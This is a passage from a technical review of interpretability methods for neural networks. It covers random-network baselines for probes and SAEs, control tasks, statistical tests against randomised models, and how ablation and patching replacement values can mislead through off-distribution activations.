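Wieting and Kiela mainly asked how much training helps encoders on practical tasks, such as classifying sentiment or types of question. They built three kinds of random encoder and trained only a logistic regression on top. Across ten tasks, the best random encoder was on average 1.7 points behind InferSent, which learns from expensive labelled data, and 0.4 points ahead of SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. The comparison with SkipThought favours the random encoders, since SkipThought used older word vectors. Trained encoders had a clearer lead where word order mattered. On top-level phrases, for example, SkipThought reached 82.1% and the best random encoder 76.2%.

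The same experiments show the effect of the classifier's capacity. Classifying questions from 300-dimensional averages of word vectors gave 81.5% accuracy. When the researchers first projected the word vectors into 4,096 random dimensions, accuracy rose to 88.8%, although the encoder was untrained. Because a longer vector gives the classifier more parameters, Wieting and Kiela recommend comparing an encoder with a random one of the same size.

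### How much data the probe gets

Zhang and Bowman found that the gap between trained and untrained networks depends heavily on how many examples the probe is trained on. Their untrained LSTM had random word vectors as well as random weights. They trained probes with one hidden layer to predict either each word's part of speech or its supertag, which is one of 1,327 finer labels for how a word combines with others. As a simpler baseline, they gave every word its most common tag in the probe's training data.

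| Probe's training data | Label | Most common tag | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All (about 50,000 sentences) | Part of speech | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| All | Supertag | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| 10% | Part of speech | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| 10% | Supertag | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| 1% | Part of speech | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| 1% | Supertag | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

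With all the data, training the LSTM seems to add only 3 points for parts of speech. With 1% of the data, it adds 20 points, and the untrained LSTM falls below the simple baseline.

Zhang and Bowman attribute this to memorisation. Given enough examples, a probe that can work out the neighbouring words from the hidden state can learn which tags go with which combinations of them. To check this, they trained probes to identify nearby words, and these did better on untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. So the similar scores at the top of the table have different causes. Neighbouring words are harder to recover from the trained model, so easier access to them can't explain its lead.

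They also found that a difference between layers can come from the architecture. Earlier researchers had reported that the first layer of a translation LSTM was better for parts of speech than the second. The untrained LSTM showed the same order, with 93.7% in the first layer and 90.5% in the second. A difference between layers is therefore not enough to show which layer learned a property during training.

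### Control tasks

Random networks are a good check on the input and the architecture. To check the probe, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and made the labels random. In their *control task* for parts of speech, every distinct word gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. If "dog" happens to draw the tag for adverbs, it is always an adverb. Knowledge of grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then define

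selectivity = task accuracy − control accuracy

A selective probe does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model made of bidirectional LSTMs. They probed for parts of speech and for each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In the control version of the head task, each distinct word always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

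| Task | Probe | Task accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Head | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the probe with the large hidden layer gained 0.1 points of accuracy over a linear probe but lost most of the selectivity. For heads, it learned the arbitrary rule slightly better than it learned English grammar. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. Hewitt and Liang raised selectivity by shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights or, for parts of speech, giving the probe fewer examples. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way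 of restraining probes, mostly did not help.

Selectivity can also change the comparison with a random network. A linear probe was almost equally accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) and on an untrained LSTM (96.3%), but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained LSTM. The probe had much less access to word identities in the trained layer, so it probably relied on something closer to parts of speech. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

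Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object to the assumption that a control task measures only the probe. If it did, control accuracy should stay the same when the network changes. They compared trained GPT-2, a transformer language model, with a version whose weights they had reset at random:

| Probe | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 |
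| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 48.75% | 35.76% | 40.81 |
| Hidden layer of 512 units | 69.58% | 45.71% | 24.43 |
| Prompting | 74.48% | 7.66% | 19.80 |

Prompting, in the last row, uses no separate classifier. The researchers train a sequence of vectors to place before the text, and GPT-2 itself outputs the label. Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three probes. But on GPT-2 with random weights, it reached only 13% accuracy for real parts of speech, about the same as always choosing the most common tag, while the probe with a hidden layer reached 48%. By that measure, prompting is the best of the three because it learns the least by itself.

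Control accuracy does depend on the network, as the objection says. A probe has to recognise words before it can memorise their tags, and some activations make that easier. Hewitt and Liang relied on this when they compared ELMo's layers, although they also wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Selectivity is best understood as a property of a probe and a set of activations together. It is still useful for choosing between probes on the same activations, but a low value does not by itself show that accuracy on the real task is due entirely to the probe.

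Probes on a randomly initialized GPT-2 also scored much lower than probes on Zhang and Bowman's randomly initialized LSTM, which had come within about 3 points of those on a trained model. This doesn't show that the transformer architecture caused the difference, because Li and colleagues trained each probe for only one pass through the data and combined the layers differently.

### The dead salmon and a test against random networks

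In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that appeared to respond significantly. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

The fish gave its name to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which proposes a statistical test against random networks. A correction for multiple tests is enough to deal with the salmon. It does not help with a probe on a random network, whose accuracy really is above chance. The test therefore asks whether a result on the trained network beats the same result on B randomised ones. If T is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and T_b its accuracy on random network b, then

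p = (1 + number of random networks with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1)

The added ones count the trained network among the draws. If it were no different from a random network, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). With B = 100:

- If no random network matches the trained one, p = 1/101 ≈ 0.0099, the smallest possible value.
- If four do, p = 5/101 ≈ 0.0495, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.
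- If five do, p = 6/101 ≈ 0.059, and the result fails.

The researchers ran three experiments, each with 100 randomised networks.

**Sentiment in BERT.** Linear probes trained on BERT's activations, averaged over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, separated positive from negative sentences much better than random guessing at every layer. No layer's result differed significantly from those of the randomised networks, although BERT's lead over them grew in later layers.

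Logistic-regression probes for parts of speech in BERT, using 500 sentences, did best in the middle layers, as in earlier work. Every layer looked informative compared with guessing, but only the middle layers did significantly better than randomised networks, and the effects measured against those networks were much smaller.

**Places in Pythia-160m.** The researchers also repeated one of the experiments in which Gurnee and Tegmark had probed language models for a map of the world. They used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their names. This time they randomised the transformer layers but kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45), and this fell to about 38% after the random layers.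 The trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings, and by the end of the network they scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

The lead of 25 standard deviations is so large mostly because the random networks differ little from each other, not because of how much the trained layers add. Most of the apparent map is already in the embeddings. The embeddings are also trained, so this null model measures what the layers contribute, not what the whole model has learned.

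The paper cautions that failing the part-of-speech test does not mean that the information is absent. Much of it is linearly available in the word embeddings and survives random layers, as expected from the equation for We. The test measures whether the trained network offers more than that. The sentiment result needs the same care, and with 1,000 sentences the test could easily miss a modest difference.

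The choice of null model also matters. The alternatives listed in the paper include networks with one randomised block, partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. A rotation would not test an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and get the same accuracy, but it could help test a claim that particular neurons carry a property.

### SAEs on random transformers

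In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs escape these problems, given that they have no labels to memorise. They randomised the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, as earlier researchers had done with image classifiers to test saliency maps.

They trained SAEs on the residual streams of trained models and of three randomised versions. One had entirely new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones, another kept the trained embeddings, and the third was the model before its first training step. They also ran the trained model on pure noise, with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token.

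To score the features, they used a common automated procedure. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then reads passages with certain tokens marked and predicts, from the description alone, whether the feature is active on those tokens. A feature is scored as more "interpretable" when these predictions are more accurate.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while noise scored near chance. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for the two versions. The noise result shows that high scores depend on each token having a consistent vector. Even random embeddings give a token the same vector every time, and a feature that detects one token is easy to describe. Fresh noise removes that consistency. Hewitt and Liang's probes had also exploited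 the fact that a word is easy to recognise from its activations.

Examples from the random networks support this. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model before training, one feature was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. A description of such a feature can be accurate even though the feature is not evidence that the network has learned a concept.

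Heap and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE finds anything in a random network. Suppose that the input x is a sum of a few features out of many, x = Dz + noise, where most entries of z are zero. A random matrix then gives

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The feature directions have changed, but z is as sparse as before, so one can still look for it with an SAE. In experiments with artificial data and word vectors, random networks with a nonlinear step even seemed to make activations sparser. The researchers don't determine which of these two effects explains the results on transformers.

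This case is only partly a rediscovery. Bricken and colleagues, who did early work on SAEs for language models, had compared trained and random one-layer transformers in 2023 and found that the automated scores differed between them. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for randomised versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. So the control was already known, and its results had been reassuring at a size where the problem was hard to see. The lapse was continuing to trust the scores on larger models without running the control again.

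### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse and left the language model alone but randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder assigns each feature a direction. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values
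- a frozen encoder, which fixes what each feature responds to, so that training can adjust only the activation threshold and the decoder
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

If the usual scores reflected whether an SAE had learned the correct features, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher than the others. The main comparison used Gemma-2-2B, another language model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 features.

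| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labelled concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most surprising, because it comes from interventions and not from fitting recorded activations.

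Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, which somewhat overstates how well they reconstruct. The restricted SAEs leave 0.21 of the variance unexplained, 40% more than the 0.15 left by fully trained ones. The soft-frozen decoder is also far from random. A unit vector with cosine similarity 0.8 to its starting point r has the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where u can be any unit vector perpendicular to r, so training can determine the direction of a component with 36% of the squared length. Even with a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, and the automated descriptions depend only on that. The experiment shows that the scores are insensitive to large restrictions on an SAE, not that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

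In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested directly whether SAEs find the right features. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE as many features as there were directions. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reconstructed about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (BatchTopK, for example, found 3). The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The directions could therefore be recovered, but an SAE could reconstruct the activations well without recovering them.

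They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real language models. All four designs now reconstructed 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Earlier tests on artificial data had gone better. In one, Heap and colleagues recovered the true features almost perfectly. But that test used only twice as many features as dimensions, while Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many, which is closer to how researchers apply SAEs in practice.

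### What can be said for SAEs

Much of the defence of SAEs comes from Heap and colleagues, who claim only that average scores do not show whether an SAE captures what a trained transformer has learned. They leave open the possibility that it does. One can also argue that an SAE on a random network works correctly, because the network passes on the sparse structure of language and the SAE describes that structure accurately. On this view, the mistake is to treat a high score as evidence of learned computation.

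There are also differences that the average scores hide. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

This entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and log 8 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Features that responded to many tokens tended to be hard to describe in random networks, but some in trained networks still fitted their descriptions, as one would expect of a feature for a concept that many words can express. The researchers call the measure preliminary and note that entropy does not directly measure abstractness, since features found in pure noise also have high entropy. Entropy is informative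 only when considered together with the quality of the description.

The type of data may matter too. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from transformers with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that rare words correspond to concepts more directly than chess tokens correspond to useful ideas in chess. A knight fork, for example, is not an input token. If they are right, random baselines should be hardest to beat where the answer can almost be read directly from the input, which would also explain the results of the sentiment probes on BERT.

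These replies support using SAEs to find candidate features, but they don't show that the standard scores are evidence that the network learned those features.

### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

The problem of probe capacity has also returned in a method that relies on interventions. To test whether a network implements a certain algorithm, researchers look for an *alignment map*, a function that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then take the part of the activations that supposedly holds a variable and swap it between two runs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

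In 2025 Sutter and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. Like Hewitt and Liang's memorising probe, the map can do the task itself. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for whether two words are the same. If the activations still identify both words, the map can compare them and label the result as the network's variable, even if the network has no such variable. After the variable's value is swapped, the map can translate back into whatever activations make the later layers give the predicted answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this result among its examples of methods that can produce explanations for random networks.

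The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, but a linear alignment map would miss a variable that a network stores nonlinearly. Earlier work on probes suggests that this can happen. After Hewitt and Liang tuned their ELMo probes for selectivity, one with two hidden layers still found grammatical heads more accurately than the bilinear one (92.8% against 91.0%), so some of the information was probably stored nonlinearly. A map flexible enough to find such a variable, however, might also produce one that the network doesn't contain. Fitting an equally flexible map to a randomised network would at least show how much of the score the map can produce by itself.

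## What does the damage from an ablation measure?

An ablation removes the information that a component carried, and it also puts the network in a state that may never occur on a real input. The drop in performance combines the two effects.

Li and Janson call these effects deletion and spoofing. The researcher wants to measure deletion. Spoofing happens when the replacement value gives later layers false information. The network may then process the input as if it were a different one, or the false information may conflict with information from the other components, so that later activations take values that did not occur in training.

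### Two units that always agree

Suppose that two units in a network, h₁ and h₂, always have the same value. On half of the inputs both are +1, and on the other half both are −1. The output is

y = h₁ − 10|h₁ − h₂|

On real data the second term is always zero, so the output is simply h₁. Ablations change it as follows:

| Ablation | Change in the output |
| --- | --- |
| Set h₂ to zero, which is also its mean | −10 |
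| Draw h₂ from another input | 0 or −20, on average −10 |
| Set h₁ to zero | −11 or −9, on average −10 |
| Draw both units from the same other input | −2, 0 or +2, on average 0 |

h₂ carries no information that h₁ lacks, but ablating either unit causes the same average drop, so the two are equally important by this measure. The drop of 10 comes entirely from the second term, which responds to a disagreement that never happens on real inputs.

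Giving one unit a realistic value can still put the network off-distribution. Drawing h₂ from another input gives it a normal value, +1 or −1, but can pair +1 with −1, which is not a normal combination. Taking both units from the same other input keeps them in agreement, and the output then changes by at most 2.

### Shuffled features

Statisticians met this problem in the inputs of their models. In 2001 Leo Breiman proposed to measure the importance of a feature by shuffling its column in the dataset and recording how much the model's error grows:

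importance of feature j = Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

Here f is the model and L is its loss on one example. Shuffling gives each example a value from another example, just like drawing h₂ from another input.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain why the results mislead. If a dataset records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men, and the model has to extrapolate to them. They tested this on data generated from a known formula, a weighted sum of features plus a little noise. Two features of weight 1 had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. When features were permuted in random forests and small neural networks, these two ranked above other features of weight 1, and often above one of weight 1.2. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct.

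Linear regression ranked the features correctly in both cases because it extrapolates in a straight line, and the true relationship was also linear. The error therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model. In another simulation, 100 neural networks learned a target that depended on only one of two correlated features. Their predictions varied much more away from the data than near it, so shuffling the irrelevant feature partly measured how each network happened to extrapolate.

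One remedy is to draw the new value from its distribution given the other features. Another is to train a new model without the feature and compare it with the original. A later version of the paper, with Zhou as a third author, refers to this extra model in its title, "Variable Importance Requires at least One More Model". In the two-unit example, both remedies give h₁ and h₂ an importance of zero because each unit completely determines the other, even though together they determine the whole output. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing correlated features together as well as individually.

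They cite earlier studies of the flaw, from 2007 onwards, and remark that its periodic reappearance had not made people use the method less. Statisticians are still working on it. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes three new ways to stop shuffling from producing impossible data, such as children who are retired.

### Retraining on the damaged images

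In image classification, the problem came up when researchers tested saliency maps by deleting the pixels that a map marked as important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to retrain the network after the deletion (this is Sara Hooker, whereas Giles Hooker wrote about shuffled features). Their benchmark is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

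1. Rank the pixels of every image by importance, according to the map.
2. Replace the top share with the average colour, in both the training and the test images.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five times, and measure their accuracy.

The case for retraining rests on a comparison that used randomly chosen pixels. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, reached 76.68% accuracy on intact ImageNet pictures. When 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Accuracy therefore fell by 76 points without retraining and by only 13 with it, so most of the original drop must have come from something other than a lack of usable information.

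On this benchmark, maps based on plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than random choice at identifying informative pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy maps did much better.

Retraining also changes what the ablation measures, from what the original network relied on to what information the data still contain. In an artificial dataset from the same paper, only 4 of the 16 features carry the label, but all 16 share a source of noise. When the researchers removed the 12 uninformative features first, the accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, while a retrained model lost no accuracy until they started removing the informative features. Hooker and colleagues count this in favour of ROAR, since the 12 features were uninformative. But the original model used those features to cancel the shared noise, like x₂ in the example from Haufe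 and colleagues, and retraining hid this dependence.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to ROAR's reasoning on related grounds. They argue that for a single trained model, the cause of a drop in confidence is clear, because replacing the features changed that model's prediction. Their own objection to unfamiliar inputs is that the result depends on accidents of training. Suppose that BERT learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and a researcher then replaces the word with BERT's mask symbol. Every importance score now depends on the model's output for the mask symbol on its own. No training example determined that output, so it reflects the random seed and other settings, while people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned.

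They removed random words from text in five ways and tested BERT and a similar transformer, RoBERTa, on the results. On film reviews, replacing the removed words with zero vectors left BERT up to 10.45 points less accurate than replacing them with the mask symbol. The same words were missing both times, so lost information cannot explain this gap.

To fix this, they included such damaged texts in training. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points. A common score of explanation quality measures how far a model's confidence falls when a researcher removes the words that an explanation marks as important. This score was up to 24 points lower on the retrained models, so the strangeness of the damaged texts probably caused some of the earlier drop in confidence.

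This remedy is harder to apply to activations, because training a language model to tolerate ablations produces a different model from the one under study.

### What to put in the component's place

By 2021, researchers had raised this warning for transformers, but only about their inputs. For attention heads and neurons, every common replacement value depends on an assumption that can fail.

| Replacement value | Assumption | How it can fail |
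| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Zero means "no information" | The component may never be near zero, and later layers may rely on its usual level |
| Mean | The average is neutral | The average of normal values may itself be abnormal, like 0 for a unit that is always +1 or −1 |
| Value from another input | A real value is safe | It may conflict with components that still reflect the current input |
| Optimised constant | The least harmful constant removes information and does little else | There may be no constant that suits every input |

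Setting activations to zero requires no data, and Li and Janson list papers from 2019 to 2024 that did this. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues chose the replacement value more carefully when they looked for the *circuit* (the set of components that together produce a behaviour) behind indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. An example of this behaviour is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They replaced activations with the mean over prompts that had the same structure but different names, to remove only information about the names.

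Also in 2022, Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about a network by resampling the activations that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. Resampling was meant to keep the test on-distribution, but it guarantees this only for individual values, not for every combination of them.

Li and Janson proposed optimised constants in 2024, with a short proof that they do the least damage of any replacement chosen without regard to the input. Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the component on every input. For any such replacement, including zero, the mean or a random draw, the expected loss is an average of g over the values used. An average cannot be lower than the minimum, so no such replacement does less damage than the constant a* that minimises g. Since a* also contains no information about the input, any additional damage from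 the other values must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on Wang's task, ablating one attention head or feedforward block of GPT-2 small at a time. The middle column of the table gives the damage from the optimal constant as a share of the damage from each method. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from a swap, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same prompt with different names. They think swaps are probably the best of the earlier measures when suitable prompts exist.

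| Replacement value | Optimal damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from another input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over prompts with other names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimised constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation had nothing to do with lost information.

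The replacement value can also determine whether a circuit looks good. Researchers evaluate a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how well it performs. With means, resampled values or swaps, an automatic search found circuits that were smaller than Wang's hand-built one and had 84% to 85% less loss. With optimised constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than Wang's. The hand-built circuit had looked poor mainly because of the values used to replace the other components.

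Some spoofing can remain even with an optimised constant, as Li and Janson acknowledge. In the two-unit example, with squared error as the loss, the best constant for h₂ is 0, and the output still drops by 10. The method can also understate a component's importance. The researcher fits the constant to the prompts of one task, so it can supply whatever the component contributes equally to all of them. A head that always signals "a name comes next" would look unimportant even if the answer depended on it.

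### Noise or a different prompt

Activation patching raises a similar question about how to corrupt the prompt. To study where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the vectors for a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", then patched in activations from the intact run to restore the answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", which produces another ordinary prompt.

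On 145 pairs of prompts about facts, the effect of restoring feedforward blocks had a clear peak around layer 16 when the corruption was noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects. It was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers the researchers restored together.

To find out why, they examined GPT-2 small as it identified indirect objects. On intact prompts, the heads that copy a name to the output, called name movers, placed 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, the attention pattern was the same but with the roles of the two names reversed. After noise, the heads divided their attention between the names (0.26 and 0.21), so the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers gave a recovery score of 1.04 after a swap, where 1 is full recovery, but only 0.49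 after noise.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't conclude that the results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise. An experiment by Li and Janson on GPT-2 XL also suggests that noise doesn't simply exaggerate effects, because there it made the difference between layers less clear. When they replaced the subject with an optimised constant instead of noise, the highest effect for a group of five attention layers rose from 20.2% to 42.6%, while the average effect in a range of apparently unimportant layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

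This is at most a partial rediscovery. The general warning about abnormal inputs was years old when researchers began to corrupt prompts with noise. But Zhang and Nanda cite both ROAR and the work of Hase and colleagues, and present their concern as the same one applied to activations.

### When abnormal activations do harm

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that copying individual coordinates between activation vectors always stays within the normal set only if every combination of individually normal values is itself normal. The two units fail this condition because only two of their four combinations occur. A disc of radius r around the origin also fails it. The disc contains (r, 0) and (0, r), but replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc,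 about 41% farther from the origin than its edge.

They then measured three kinds of intervention on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. Another replaces the activation with an SAE's reconstruction. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a linear alignment map to find a direction along which values can be swapped between runs. All three moved activations further from natural ones than natural samples are from each other. This shows that the problem affects more than one method, but it doesn't estimate how many published results are wrong.

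An abnormal activation can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

so adding v changes nothing downstream, however unusual h + v is. The same holds if later layers respond only to the sign of a value and the intervention changes only its size.

One of their harmful examples closely resembles the two units. Let the output be

y = h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2

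and suppose that h₁ and h₂ are equal on all real inputs, so that only h₃ and h₄ matter. Input A has the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and output 1. Input B has (3, 3, −1, −1) and output −1. Copying h₂ from B into A gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and the output becomes −1. This is exactly B's output, so a researcher would conclude that h₂ carries the decision, though it has no net effect on any real input. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

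In another example, which does not depend on cancellation, adding the average difference between two classes flips a small network's answer. On one of the inputs, however, it does so only by activating a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. In some contexts, activating this unit also makes the network give a third answer that it would not otherwise give. A patch can therefore look correct in every context the researcher tried and still fail in a new one.

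Whether such a case is harmful depends on the claim. The patch does control the answer, which supports a claim about control but not the claim that the network normally reaches the answer this way. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues trained DAS to keep swapped activations close to natural ones. On artificial data, this reduced a measure of the distance between them from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% throughout. They had no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

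### Planting a wrong mechanism

Such a method is hard to test, because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting wrong mechanisms themselves. They added units to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each unit computes

a = max(0, uᵀx − b)

where x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. They set the threshold b slightly above the highest value of uᵀx on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. But an intervention that pushes x beyond its normal range can switch the unit on and change the answer.

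One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". An intervention succeeded if it produced the answer to the other prompt in a pair. The researchers then switched the planted units off and repeated the intervention. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million interventions, including patches, average differences and DAS, but no zero or mean ablations.

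Three of the four kinds of planted pathway make individual neurons unusually active. The fourth, called in-range, spreads its effect over 128 existing neurons and keeps each neuron's activation within its normal range, so only the combination of activations is abnormal.

The simplest way to detect a wrong mechanism is to measure how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen propose a test that examines later neurons, called Hidden-Pathway Contribution. It reruns the intervention while forcing each later neuron into its range on natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves the later activations towards similar natural ones, which can also correct abnormal combinations of activations.

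The table gives results for the pronoun task. Each score is the probability that a detector rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. The "visible" pathway acts on 64 existing neurons without limiting their range.

| Model | Planted pathway | Distance from natural activations | Forcing neurons into range | Variant for combinations |
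| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | Visible | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 small | In-range | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Visible | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | In-range | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Visible | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B | In-range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Visible | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | In-range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

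In every row, distance from natural activations was worse than guessing at telling interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism from genuine successes. The wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a planted pathway lets a small change in activations change the answer. Software that only flags unusual activations at the point of intervention would miss them.

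The high scores for visible pathways call for some caution. Forcing neurons into range nearly undoes what the researchers planted, and they describe these pathways as a sanity check. The scores are also unstable. Pooling all the interventions instead of averaging over configurations lowered the score for GPT-2 small from 0.87 to 0.68. Repeating one configuration on a different graphics processor lowered a score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

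Methods that search for an effective intervention are especially likely to use a wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with pathways of the first three kinds. These pathways supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on pronouns. In GPT-2 small, penalizing unnatural downstream activity reduced this share of successes from nearly 100% to under 5%.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a restricted form of DAS that could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on "is" and "are" relied on such neurons when the fewest directions were excluded. However, the same check detected at least 80% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible planted pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones.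 It would therefore miss a network like the two units, where each value is normal but the combination is not.

### When a cheap ablation is good enough

One inexpensive check is to patch in both directions. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show what the comparison measures. Let Y(r, m) be the output when the rest of the network runs on prompt r and the component has its value from prompt m. With prompts 1 and 0, they define

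interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

The interaction is the difference between the component's effect in a run on prompt 1 and its effect in a run on prompt 0. If the component's contribution only added to everything else, the interaction would be zero.

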